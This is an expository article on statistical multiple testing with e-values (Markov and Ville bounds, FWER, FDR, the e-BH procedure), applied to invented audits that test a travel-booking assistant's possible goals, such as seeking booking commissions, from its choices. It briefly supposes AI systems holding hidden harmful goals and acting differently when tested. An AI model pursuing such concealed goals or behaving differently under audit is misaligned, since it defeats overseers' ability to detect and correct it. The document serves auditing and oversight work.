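# Controlling false rejections when many goal hypotheses are tested with e-values

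## Goals as hypotheses, e-values as evidence, and the errors to be limited

Multiple testing means testing many hypotheses at once. Each test carries a small risk of rejecting a true hypothesis, and across dozens of tests those risks add up. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians have developed procedures that use a batch of e-values to choose which hypotheses to reject, while keeping errors under a limit the analyst sets beforehand.

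An auditor who wants to know an AI system's goals may be unable to read them from its code or weights, but can watch what it chooses and ask which goals those choices rule out. There can easily be dozens of candidate goals. A false rejection rules out a goal that the system does have, and if that goal is harmful, nobody will look for it again. The procedures for limiting such errors come from general statistics, and there seems to be no published study that applies e-BH, the best-known one for e-values, to the goals of an AI system. The theorems below therefore come from statistics, and the audits are invented examples with worked arithmetic.

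### From a goal to a null hypothesis

To test a goal such as "the system wants to save money", the auditor needs a behaviour model, a rule p_k that gives the probability of each available choice if the system pursues goal k. Without one, almost any single choice is compatible with the goal. The goal and its model together make a goal hypothesis, which serves as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. Rejecting it rules the goal out. If the auditor doesn't reject it, the goal remains a candidate, but the test hasn't shown that the system has it.

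For example, an assistant that books business travel might have to pick one of three flights. Under the goal "lowest fare", the flights are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, from cheapest to most expensive. The logit model, a standard model in economics, makes the probability of choosing each flight proportional to the exponential of its value, which gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a model gave the most expensive flight zero probability, choosing it once by mistake would refute the goal outright, so auditors should be wary of zero probabilities.

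Goal hypotheses can be rivals or partial aims. If the auditor thinks the assistant has one overall goal and lists forty candidates, such as the lowest fare, the shortest journey, the highest commission for the booking site or the best rating from the traveller, these are rivals, because at most one can be true. The auditor could instead test whether the assistant follows the company's travel policy in at least 90% of the choices where the policy is at stake, and whether it withholds the traveller's personal data from vendors in at least 90% of the choices where that is at stake. These are partial aims. A well-behaved assistant has both, and an auditor might test forty such aims that are all true.

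Tests of this general kind already exist for one hypothesis at a time. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an algorithm that lets one agent run a significance test on its model of another agent while the two interact. The algorithm learns the distribution of its test statistic during the interaction, and its correctness is guaranteed asymptotically, in the limit of long interactions.

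Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, tests the broader null that an agent maximises some unspecified utility function. The main example is a radar that adapts to the aircraft it tracks. By Afriat's theorem, a noise-free record of choices fits utility maximisation exactly when a certain set of inequalities has a solution. For a noisy record, the test finds the smallest slack that makes the inequalities solvable, and rejects the null if noise alone would produce at least that much slack with probability at most a chosen γ. This keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below γ.

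### The e-value as a bet

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain the definition through a wager. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that returns E dollars, where E depends on what happens next. If the null hypothesis is true, the contract returns at most a dollar on average, so a return of twenty dollars is a reason to doubt the null. (The "E-values" of the gene-matching program BLAST and of sensitivity analysis in causal inference are different things that happen to share the name.)

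The auditor can build such a contract from the behaviour model. Before a choice, the auditor writes down a second set of probabilities, q, which describes how the system might choose if it does not have the goal. After the choice, the auditor computes q(choice)/p_k(choice). Under the null each choice occurs with probability p_k(choice), so the expected value of the ratio is the sum, over all choices, of p_k(choice) × q(choice)/p_k(choice). The p_k cancels and leaves the sum of the q's, which is 1. (Choices with p_k equal to zero drop out of the sum, and the expectation can then fall below 1 but never rise above it.)

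For a run of n choices the auditor multiplies the ratios:

E_n = q(choice 1)/p_k(choice 1) × … × q(choice n)/p_k(choice n)

Whatever has happened so far, the next ratio has expected value at most 1 under the null, so multiplying by it cannot raise the expected value of the product above 1. The choices need not be independent. The model p_k may depend on the history, and the auditor may revise q as evidence comes in, as long as each q is fixed before the choice it applies to. Statisticians call E_n a likelihood ratio. Ramdas and Wang show that when the null is a single model, every e-value that cannot be enlarged has this form.

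In the travel policy example, the null hypothesis is that the assistant honours the policy at least 90% of the time. This covers a family of models, and the auditor uses the one at the boundary, which gives honouring the policy a probability of 0.9 and violating it 0.1. The auditor bets q = 0.5 on each outcome. A violation then multiplies the e-value by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an honouring choice multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. If the assistant violates the policy in four choices out of ten, the e-value is 5⁴ × (5/9)⁶, or about 18.4.

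This must be an e-value for every honouring rate the null allows, not only for the lowest, 0.9. If the true rate is r, one factor has expected value r × 5/9 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 40r/9. This is exactly 1 at r = 0.9 and falls as r rises, to 0.78 at r = 0.95 and 0.56 at r = 1, so it is at most 1 throughout the null. Ramdas and Wang prove the same for a wide class of one-sided hypotheses.

The partial aim is that the assistant keeps to the policy in "at least 90% of the choices", but the calculation needs a probability of at least 90% at each choice, given everything that came before. Suppose an assistant always keeps to the policy on short trips but does so only 75% of the time on long ones. If 40% of trips are long, its average is exactly 90% and the partial aim is true, but an auditor who happens to test only long trips may well reject the aim. The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing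 each test situation independently and at random from the full range of trips, and fixing the bet before the draw, at least if the assistant carries no memory from one test to the next.

### Choosing the bet

Any q below 0.9 for honouring the policy would have given a valid e-value. The choice matters for how fast evidence builds up when the null is false. Because the factors multiply, the useful measure is the expected logarithm of a factor, which Ramdas and Wang call the e-power; it is largest when q equals the true rate. Turned back from logarithms into a typical factor per choice, it gives these figures for the travel policy:

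| True honouring rate | Typical factor with q = 0.5 | Choices to reach 20 | Typical factor with q = true rate | Choices to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | about 6 | 1.67 | about 6 |
| 70% | 1.07 | about 42 | 1.17 | about 20 |
| 80% | 0.86 | shrinks instead | 1.05 | about 67 |

In the last row, an assistant that honours the policy 80% of the time does not have the aim, yet the bet q = 0.5 loses against it, and more data only makes the e-value smaller. This happens because the bet was designed to detect an assistant that violates the policy much more often. One remedy is to set q using an estimate from the earlier choices; another is to spread the stake over several values of q from the start. Ramdas and Wang tried both on simulated normal data, in runs of 500 observations, and found that for large samples the evidence grows at about the same rate as for a bettor who knows the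 truth.

The auditor may not choose q after seeing the results, because a bet placed then is no longer an e-value. With q = 0.6, the same ten choices would give about 22.5 instead of 18.4, but 0.6 looks attractive only because six of the ten choices honoured the policy.

### The error bound, at a fixed time and at any time

Suppose the auditor rejects a goal hypothesis whenever its e-value reaches 1/α, where α is the level, the error probability that the auditor is willing to accept. At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a false rejection, and the proof takes two lines. Let I equal 1 if E ≥ 1/α and 0 otherwise. Then I ≤ αE in every case: if I is 1, αE is at least 1, and if I is 0, αE is at least 0 because E is nonnegative. Taking expected values under a true null gives

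P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

Every guarantee of this kind assumes that p_k describes how a system with goal k behaves. If it does not, the auditor may have refuted p_k without refuting the hypothesis that the system has goal k.

The auditor's e-value of 18.4 is just below the threshold of 20. The auditor would naturally want to test a little longer, since one more violation would raise the e-value to about 92, though one more honouring choice would lower it to about 10. Whether this is allowed depends on a stronger property than the one defined so far.

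An e-process is a running e-value, E₁, E₂, …, that remains an e-value whenever the auditor decides to stop. That decision may use only the record of what is known at the time, called the filtration. For example, the auditor may stop because the last three choices were violations, but not after peeking at the next one. The running likelihood ratio above is an e-process, so the auditor may continue to an eleventh choice.

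Ville's inequality extends Markov's bound to the whole course of a test. If the null is true, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof uses an auditor who stops when the e-process first reaches 1/α, or after n choices if it hasn't done so by then. The value at that point is an e-value by the definition of an e-process, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 1/α is at most α. This holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of choices.

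The order of events now matters. Suppose the first two of the ten choices were violations. The e-process would reach 25 after two choices, and an auditor with the rule "reject on first reaching 20" could reject there. If the test then continued to ten choices and the e-process fell to 18.4, the rejection would still stand, because Ville's inequality covers the whole path. However, the auditor cannot report the highest point of the run as if it were an e-value. Ville's inequality also doesn't protect against a record from which someone has dropped the inconvenient choices. Stopping is more delicate when several e-processes run side by side, which a separate section covers.

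### E-values and p-values

The more familiar measure of evidence is the p-value, a number that falls at or below α with probability at most α when the null is true, for every α. Small p-values count against the null, as do large e-values. If the assistant honours the policy at a rate of 90%, the probability of four or more violations in the ten bookings is 0.013, which is the p-value. At level 0.05, we reject the aim using this p-value but not using the e-value of 18.4.

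By Markov's inequality, 1/E is a p-value for any e-value E, and here it equals 0.054. Vovk and Wang (2020) prove in *E-values* that no other rule for converting e-values to p-values does better in general. If a rule gave less than 1/t for some e-value t above 1, its "p-value" would be too small too often for a bet that pays t with probability 1/t and nothing otherwise.

Many decreasing functions, called calibrators, can convert p-values into e-values. Vovk and Wang show that any nonnegative decreasing function will do if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. The function 1/p fails this condition because its area is infinite, but 1/√p − 1 satisfies it. This calibrator converts the p-value of 0.013 into an e-value of about 7.8, well below the 18.4 that the auditor obtained by betting directly. Converting back by taking the reciprocal of 7.8 gives a p-value of only 0.13, so the round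 trip loses evidence.

P-values can have more power than e-values, meaning a better chance of rejecting a null that is false. With ten choices, the p-value test rejects at four violations and the e-value test at five. If the assistant honours the policy half the time, the p-value test rejects with probability 83% and the e-value test with probability 62%. The e-value test is also much stricter than the 5% limit on false rejections requires. If the assistant honours the policy exactly 90% of the time, the test's chance of a false rejection is about 0.16%. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, accept that p-values will often give the more powerful test when the modelling assumptions hold. An auditor with a fixed number of choices, a trusted model and one decision to make should probably use a p-value.

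Audits are rarely that simple. If the auditor computes an ordinary p-value after every choice and stops at the first one below 0.05, the error rate rises above 5%, and in many standard tests it reaches 100% if the auditor continues long enough. Even when the record is finished, the p-value can depend on the plan for stopping. Ramdas and Wang consider eight coin tosses that all land heads except the third. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078. Someone who receives the data without the plan cannot tell which p-value applies, but the likelihood-ratio e-value is valid and has the same value under both plans.

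Sequential testing can also make up for its apparent loss of power by needing fewer observations on average. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Wald's sequential test, which tracks the likelihood ratio and stops when it reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needed about 138 on average when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased, with slightly higher power. It needed fewer tosses partly because it stops early when a rejection looks unlikely, which an auditor who only waits for rejections does not do.

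### Why many tests need their own error rates

If the assistant has all forty partial aims and the auditor tests each at level 0.05 on independent evidence, the probability of wrongly rejecting at least one can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The expected number of wrongly rejected aims can be as high as two.

The 87% is an upper bound, and a cautious test can fall well below it. If the assistant honours every aim at exactly 90% and the auditor sees ten choices for each, the probability of at least one false rejection is about 40% with the p-value test from the last section and about 6% with the e-value test. The 6% owes more to the particular number of choices and the bet than to any protection the test provides, and another design could come much closer to 87%.

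An auditor therefore needs an error rate for the whole list. R is the number of goal hypotheses the auditor rejects, and V is the number of false rejections, meaning rejected hypotheses that are true.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. Keeping it at or below 5% means at least 95% of such audits contain no false rejections. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995, is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio counted as 0 when the auditor rejects nothing. The name comes from sciences in which rejecting a null counts as a discovery; in an audit of goals, the "discovery" is that the system lacks a goal.

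Suppose the auditor rejects ten of the forty aims, and the assistant has one of the ten. This audit counts as a failure for the FWER, just as it would with ten mistakes, but adds a share of only 0.1 to the FDR. Since V/R is never more than 1, and is 0 whenever V is 0, the FDR can never exceed the FWER, so a procedure that limits the FWER also limits the FDR. The reverse does not hold unless all the nulls are true, in which case every rejection is false, V/R is 1 whenever there is a rejection, and the two rates are equal. The FDR is more lenient and so allows more rejections on a long list, and e-BH controls this rate. With rival goals, at most one null can be true, so V can never exceed 1, which changes the choice between the two rates.

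The FDR is an average over audits, so an auditor can infer little from a limit on it about any particular list of rejections. An FDR of 5% could mean that every list of twenty rejections contains one mistake, or that nineteen lists in twenty contain no mistakes and the other contains only mistakes.

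## One true goal among forty rivals: the choice of error rate

Suppose the auditor tests forty rival goals for the travel assistant, each at level 0.05, and rejects every goal whose e-value reaches 20. Because at most one of the goals can be true, the auditor doesn't need the usual Bonferroni correction. That correction would divide the level by forty and raise the threshold from 20 to 800.

If the assistant's goal is the highest commission, the only possible false rejection is that of "highest commission", whatever the results of the other 39 tests. With the threshold of 20, Markov's inequality limits the probability of that rejection to 5%. If the assistant's goal is missing from the list, no false rejection is possible. The FWER is therefore at most 5%. The same argument works for p-values or any other valid test.

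Bonferroni's proof adds up the error probabilities of the true nulls, so the auditor only has to allow for as many nulls as can be true together. Statisticians call hypotheses "restricted combinations" when logic rules out some sets of true nulls, and *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) traces the large literature on them to a 1986 paper by Shaffer. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) give the example of the claims A = B, A = C and B = C. Exactly two of them can't be true at once, because any two imply the third. Forty unrestricted hypotheses have about 1.1 trillion possible sets of true nulls, but forty rivals have only 41, because either one goal is true or none is.

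The goals that the auditor has not rejected form a confidence set. If the assistant has one of the forty goals, the set contains it with probability at least 95%. This also holds when the auditor eliminates goals one at a time as the evidence comes in. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (de Heide, 2026) shows that if each test stays valid at every moment, the last remaining goal is the wrong one with probability at most α, without any correction for the number of goals. The result assumes that the true goal is on the list. It allows the auditor to choose each new test situation based on earlier results.

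### How the correction can come back

De Heide's note starts from a puzzle in best-arm identification, a neighbouring field in which an algorithm samples K options with unknown average payoffs and has to name the best one. Only one statement of the form "option i is best" is true, yet the standard proofs divide the error probability among K − 1 events. They do this because the algorithms compare each option with every competitor separately, and losing any one of its K − 1 comparisons eliminates the true best option.

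An auditor can make the same mistake when testing the goal "lowest fare" by comparing its behaviour model with that of each of its 39 rivals. Each comparison gives a likelihood ratio that is a valid e-value against "lowest fare". But if the auditor rejects the goal when any of the 39 ratios reaches 20, the bound on the error probability is 39 × 5%, or 195%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. The auditor could raise the threshold to 39 × 20 = 780, but it is better to average the ratios and keep the threshold of 20, since an average of e-values is itself an e-value. If any single ratio reaches 780, the average is at least 20, so averaging never rejects later than the higher threshold would. It rejects sooner when several rivals explain the choices well.

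Having more rivals still increases the number of choices needed. The logit model for three flights gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If different goals rank the test flights in unrelated ways, each choice multiplies the ratio of the true goal's model to a false one's by a typical factor of 1.78. An auditor who knew which rival to bet on would reach 20 after about 5 choices. One who spreads the stake evenly over 39 rivals may need about 12, if only the true goal explains the choices well. Adding the Bonferroni correction would raise this to about 18 with no benefit, because averaging over the rivals already accounts for their number.

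De Heide notes that in best-arm identification the factor K − 1 is inside a logarithm, so it becomes unimportant as the permitted error probability shrinks towards zero. At 5% it still matters, and most of the 12 choices in this example are needed to account for the number of rivals.

### Why the false discovery rate is a weak criterion for rivals

The FDR is the more popular error rate for long lists, and an auditor with forty hypotheses might well reach for it. Consider an auditor who looks at no data and rejects all forty goals. If one of them is true, the false share of the rejections is 1/40, or 2.5%. This auditor controls the FDR at 5%, and has also ruled out the assistant's actual goal with certainty. (The example has no published source, but it needs only the definition of the FDR.)

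Rejecting goals at random gives the same expected false share as rejecting all forty. If the auditor rejects r goals at random, the true one is among them with probability r/40, and in that case it makes up 1/r of the rejections. The expected false share is therefore r/40 × 1/r = 1/40, whatever r is. The FWER is r/40, which rises from 2.5% for one rejection to 100% for forty. With any list of at least twenty rivals, an auditor who rejects everything keeps the expected false share at or below 5%, and adding absurd goals to the list lowers it further.

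Testing more systems doesn't help. With twenty systems and forty rivals for each, the auditor has 800 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. If the auditor rejects all 800, the share of false rejections is again 20/800 = 2.5%, even though the auditor has rejected the true goal of every system.

Partial aims behave differently, because many of them can be true together. An auditor who rejects everything then has a false share equal to the fraction of aims the assistant has:

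| List of hypotheses | True nulls | False share if the auditor rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Forty rivals, one system | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Forty rivals for each of twenty systems | 20 of 800 | 2.5% |
| Forty partial aims, ten of which the system has | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Forty partial aims, all of which the system has | 40 of 40 | 100% |

The auditor needs evidence to keep the FDR at 5% in the last two rows, so the FDR is a real constraint for partial aims. It is often a sensible one, because an auditor who flags ten aims for further investigation can usually tolerate an occasional mistake among them.

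Xu and colleagues suggest controlling the FWER for small sets of rejections, where the FDR may mean little, and the FDR for large ones. When the goals are rivals, large sets are the problem, because rejecting the one true goal counts for less in the FDR with each further rejection. For this reason, the refined form of e-BH in the next section can reject even the last surviving goal.

For rivals, then, the auditor should control the FWER. Applying the threshold of 20 to each of the twenty systems separately limits the expected share of systems whose true goal the auditor rejects to 5%. If the audits are independent, the probability of rejecting at least one true goal can still be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To limit that probability to 5% as well, the auditor has to correct for the twenty nulls that can be true together, but not for all 800, so the threshold becomes 400 instead of 16,000.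 *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) calls this kind of bound the Bonferroni–Shaffer inequality.

The auditor could also turn partial aims into rivals. Each combination of the forty aims fully describes which aims the assistant has, so exactly one combination is correct. The auditor would test every combination at 5% without correction, and reject an aim only after rejecting all the combinations that include it. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) applies this principle to rankings, and notes that the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Forty aims have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the method is impractical here without a shortcut.

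### The Bayesian reading of the same e-values

A Bayesian would approach the forty rivals by giving each a prior probability, updating on the assistant's choices and reading off the posterior probabilities. The two approaches are closer than they look. Let w_k be the prior probability of goal k, with the forty priors adding up to 1, and let p_k now stand for the probability that goal k gives to the whole record of choices. Suppose the auditor bets with the prior mixture of all forty goals, including the one under test:

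q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₄₀p₄₀

The e-value against goal k is q/p_k. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of goal k is w_k p_k/q. The product of the two is w_k, and so

E_k = prior probability of goal k / posterior probability of goal k.

An e-value of 20 means the data have cut the probability of the goal to a twentieth of what it was. The auditor can place the same bet one choice at a time by weighting the forty predictions for the next choice by their current posterior probabilities. This fixes q before each choice, as the rule requires.

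In this example, four rival goals each have a prior of 25%, and the assistant books one of three flights on each of eight trips. Under each goal, the booked flight earns 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on whether it ranks first, second or third by that goal. Under the logit model, the probability of the whole record given a goal is proportional to the exponential of the total points under that goal.

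| Goal | Points out of 16 | Posterior probability | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest commission | 13 | 93.4% | 0.27 |
| Best traveller rating | 10 | 4.7% | 5.4 |
| Shortest journey | 9 | 1.7% | 14.6 |
| Lowest fare | 7 | 0.23% | 108 |

The auditor rejects only "lowest fare". A Bayesian who wants the smallest set of goals with at least 95% of the posterior probability would keep the two most probable and also drop "shortest journey".

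Suppose the auditor had begun with a prior of only 1% for "highest commission" and 33% for each of the others. The same eight trips would leave "highest commission" with a posterior probability of 30%, behind "best traveller rating" with 49%. The largest e-value would be 13.4, against "lowest fare", and the auditor would reject none of the goals. A poor prior makes the e-values weaker but not invalid. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true goal's posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%, whichever goal the assistant has and whatever prior the auditor used.

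Unlike the e-value, the posterior gives the probability of each goal given the observed choices. An auditor deciding whether to withdraw the assistant can weigh that probability against the harm each goal would do. But the posterior depends on the prior. Averaged over systems whose goals occur as often as the prior assumes, a goal with a posterior probability of 5% is the true one in 5% of cases, but for a particular system the posterior may be far off. If a harmful goal has a prior of 0.1%, a 95% Bayesian set may leave it out before the assistant has made any choices, and the set is then certain to be wrong for a system with that goal. The e-value test keeps every goal, including those the auditor thought unlikely, until the assistant's choices count against it. Its guarantee is therefore more relevant if the main worry is ruling out a rare and harmful goal by mistake. An auditor can report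 both numbers from the same calculation.

### If the auditor rejects every goal

An auditor may reject every goal on the list for one of three reasons. The list may be incomplete, because the assistant has a goal that nobody thought of or has no single goal. The list may contain the right goal with the wrong behaviour model. Or the list and the models may be right and the auditor rejected the true goal by chance, which happens with probability at most 5% in that case. When every goal is rejected, the probability that the list or a model is wrong also depends on how good the list was likely to be, so it need not be 95%.

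A wrong behaviour model is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant does seek the lowest fare but is less consistent than the auditor assumed, and books the three flights with probabilities 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It still books the cheapest flight most often, but a well-chosen bet against the auditor's model would reach an e-value of 20 after about 45 choices, and the auditor would rule out a goal that the assistant has. The auditor can guard against this by listing each goal in several versions, from very consistent to rather erratic, and rejecting the goal only when every version has been rejected. The versions are also rivals, so adding them requires no correction for multiple testing.

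The choice of bet determines whether an incomplete list can show up at all. With the prior mixture, the posterior probabilities always add up to 1. At least one goal must therefore have a posterior no smaller than its prior, which means an e-value of at most 1. An auditor who reads all forty e-values at a single moment can never find them all above 20, however badly the list fits. If the true goal is missing, the posterior simply piles up on the listed goals that resemble it most. (An auditor who rejects each goal when it first reaches 20 could still lose them all, at different moments.)

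The remedy is to stake part of the bet on a prediction from outside the list. For example, the auditor could stake half on the prior mixture and half on the prediction that the three flights are equally likely. This at most halves the e-values that the mixture alone would have given. If the assistant has an unlisted goal whose rankings are unrelated to the listed ones, the second half of the bet grows against each listed goal by a typical factor of 1.36 per choice and reaches the required 40 after about 12 choices. This remedy works less well when the missing goal resembles a listed one.

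### Goals that predict the same choices

Suppose that in every test the cheapest flight pays the highest commission, the second cheapest pays the second highest, and so on. "Lowest fare" and "highest commission" then give the same probability to every choice, so as claims about behaviour in these tests, they are both true or both false. Their e-values are equal if the auditor uses the same bet against both, and their posterior probabilities stay in the same ratio as their priors. More bookings of this kind would not distinguish them, nor would any correction for multiple testing. But if the assistant books the cheapest flight on a single trip where it pays the lowest commission, the likelihood ratio in favour of "lowest fare" is 0.67/0.09, or about 7.4. A second such booking raises it to about 55.

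Two goals with identical predictions are not rivals in the tests, because both nulls can be true. An auditor who makes the same bet against both rejects them at the same moment, so the FWER stays at 5%. With different bets, it could rise to 10%. It is simplest to treat such goals as one hypothesis and report whether the choices have ruled out the whole group.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have studied this problem extensively. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, note that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. Researchers often respond by estimating the feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. This can be too crude, because a reward function is either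 in the set or out of it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, instead measure how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best achievable under a given reward function.

In their example, someone who could eat a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin. A reward function that values the three at 0.99, 1 and 0 is not in the feasible set, because the cake would have been slightly better. A second, which values them at 0, 1 and 0, is not in the set either. The muffin falls short of the best option by only 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second, so the first is much more compatible with the choice. A third reward function, with values of 0.99, 0 and 1, also has a shortfall of 0.01, so it is exactly as compatible as the first. Yet if the muffins ran out, the cake would be best under the first and the soup under the third.

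The shortfall measures how much a mismatch matters, which the e-value does not. An e-value grows with the amount of data, so after enough choices the auditor will reject even a goal that describes the assistant almost perfectly. Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm that, with high probability, estimates the shortfall to within a chosen margin ε for all the reward functions under consideration at once. An auditor who wants to keep every reward function with a shortfall of at most Δ can therefore keep those with an estimate of at most Δ + ε. Like the surviving goals in the e-value test, these form a confidence set, which can include infinitely many reward functions.

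However, the reason for skipping the correction no longer applies if an auditor switches to hypotheses of the form "goal k is compatible with the behaviour to within Δ", because several of these can be true together, as the first and third reward functions show. Testing each hypothesis at 5% still limits the probability of wrongly rejecting each compatible goal to 5%, but the probability of wrongly rejecting at least one of them can be higher.

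Surviving goals can also imply different choices in situations that the auditor has not tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about a system's behaviour in such situations, assuming that the system is competent and acts on some internal model of the world. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen. If the patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model gives the first treatment a 20% chance of success and the second 80%, while the other model gives them 80% and 40%. The observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose, even though its goal is the same in both cases.

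Bellot and colleagues find conditions under which an observer can rule out some of a system's decisions in a new situation, and observing the system in several environments tightens their bounds. But if the system learns that something has changed and the observer has no information about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour is on record. The same is true if the system pursues a substitute for the utility that the observer measures and nothing is known about how the two are related. These limits apply even if the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and a later section gives reasons to doubt that it does.

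The system's beliefs matter in the tested situations too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that without further assumptions, behaviour alone isn't enough to identify both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many pairs of goal and model produce the same behaviour. If the travel assistant seeks the lowest fare but works from last month's prices, its bookings may look like those of an assistant with a different goal. An auditor who then rejects "lowest fare" has ruled out only an assistant that seeks the lowest fare and knows the current prices. Giving the assistant the current prices before each test would remove this particular ambiguity, as long as it uses them.

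## A fixed list tested at once: the e-BH procedure

An auditor has a set of transcripts of the travel assistant at work and wants to test ten partial aims, such as keeping to the travel policy, protecting the traveller's data and staying within the budget. Each transcript provides evidence about several aims. Once all the transcripts are in, the auditor computes one e-value for each aim. The e-values, from largest to smallest, are 240, 90, 41, 26, 19, 17, 12, 2, 0.8 and 0.3.

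Many of these aims could be true together, so the FDR is a sensible error rate, and the auditor wants to keep it at or below 10%. Wang and Ramdas designed e-BH for this purpose, as the counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR with p-values. With K hypotheses and level α, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the k-th largest e-value with the threshold K/(kα), for every k from 1 to K.
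3. Find the largest k for which the e-value reaches its threshold, and reject the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. If there is no such k, reject nothing.

With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100/k.

| k | k-th largest e-value | Threshold 100/k | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 41 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | no |
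| 6 | 17 | 16.7 | yes |
| 7 | 12 | 14.3 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 12.5 | no |
| 9 | 0.8 | 11.1 | no |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | no |

The largest k that qualifies is 6, so the auditor rejects six aims. The fifth e-value is below its own threshold of 20, but the auditor still rejects that aim because with six rejections the threshold for all of them is 16.7. Under Bonferroni's correction, the threshold would be 100 and the auditor would reject only one aim. Without any correction, the threshold would be 10 and the auditor would reject seven.

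### Why the guarantee survives shared transcripts

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. Let R be the number of rejections. By the third step, every rejected hypothesis has an e-value E_k of at least K/(αR), which is the same as saying that 1/R is at most αE_k/K. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the false share of the rejections. The false share is therefore at most the sum of αE_k/K over all the true nulls, whether or not the auditor rejected them. A true null's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. If K₀ of the K nulls are true, taking expected values gives

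FDR ≤ αK₀/K.

If the assistant has all ten aims, the bound is 10%. If it has only four of them, the bound is 4%.

The proof makes no assumption about how the e-values are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. This matters when the auditor tests many aims on the same transcripts. An assistant that misreads a request may break the travel policy, overspend and choose a poor connection in a single booking, which raises three e-values together. For other aims, evidence against one tends to come with a lack of evidence against the other. For example, an assistant that books a distant hotel to save money probably hasn't overspent on that booking. The auditor would find it hard to model all these links, and e-BH doesn't require it.

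Without further assumptions, no better bound is possible. Suppose the assistant has all ten aims, and the ten e-values all equal 10 with probability 10% and all equal 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1, so all ten are valid. Whenever they equal 10, they reach the tenth threshold and the auditor rejects all ten aims, so the FDR is exactly 10%.

Wang and Ramdas also show that if the expected e-value of the true nulls exceeds 1, the FDR bound rises in proportion. For example, if a slightly wrong behaviour model raises that expected value to 1.2, a 10% bound becomes 12%. They know of no equally simple result for p-value procedures.

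The proof requires only that every rejected e-value is at least K/(αR), so any set of rejections with this property has the same guarantee, even if the auditor picks the set after seeing the results. In the example, the auditor could report only the first three aims, because 41 is above 100/3, but not the second aim alone, because 90 is below the threshold of 100 for a single rejection.

The proof still works if some true nulls have e-values with expected values above 1, as long as the expected values across all the true nulls add up to at most K. Statisticians call numbers with this property compound e-values. For example, the auditor could multiply five of the ten e-values by 1.5 and the other five by 0.5, if these weights are fixed before the auditor sees the data. Xu and colleagues cite a proof by Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas that every procedure that controls the FDR is e-BH applied to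 some set of compound e-values. This is true because we can assign K/(αR) to each of the R hypotheses the procedure rejects and 0 to the others. The expected values for the true nulls then add up to K/α times the FDR, which is at most K because the FDR is at most α, and e-BH rejects exactly the same hypotheses. The result doesn't show which compound e-values an auditor should use.

### Comparison with the procedures for p-values

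The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K. Applying e-BH to a list of e-values is the same as applying BH to their reciprocals. But the bound αK₀/K holds for BH on ordinary p-values only under conditions such as independence or a form of positive dependence. Roughly, positive dependence means that if one true null has a small p-value, the other p-values tend to be small too.

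BH can exceed its target FDR even with only two aims. Suppose both null hypotheses are true and the auditor uses BH with α = 0.1. The auditor rejects at least one null if either p-value is at most 0.05 or if both are at most 0.1. Suppose also that the p-values are never both below 0.05, but whenever one lies between 0.05 and 0.1, so does the other. The first p-value is below 0.05 in 5% of audits, the second in a different 5%, and both lie between 0.05 and 0.1 in a further 5%. The auditor therefore makes a false rejection in 15% of audits, and because both nulls are true, the FDR is also 15%.

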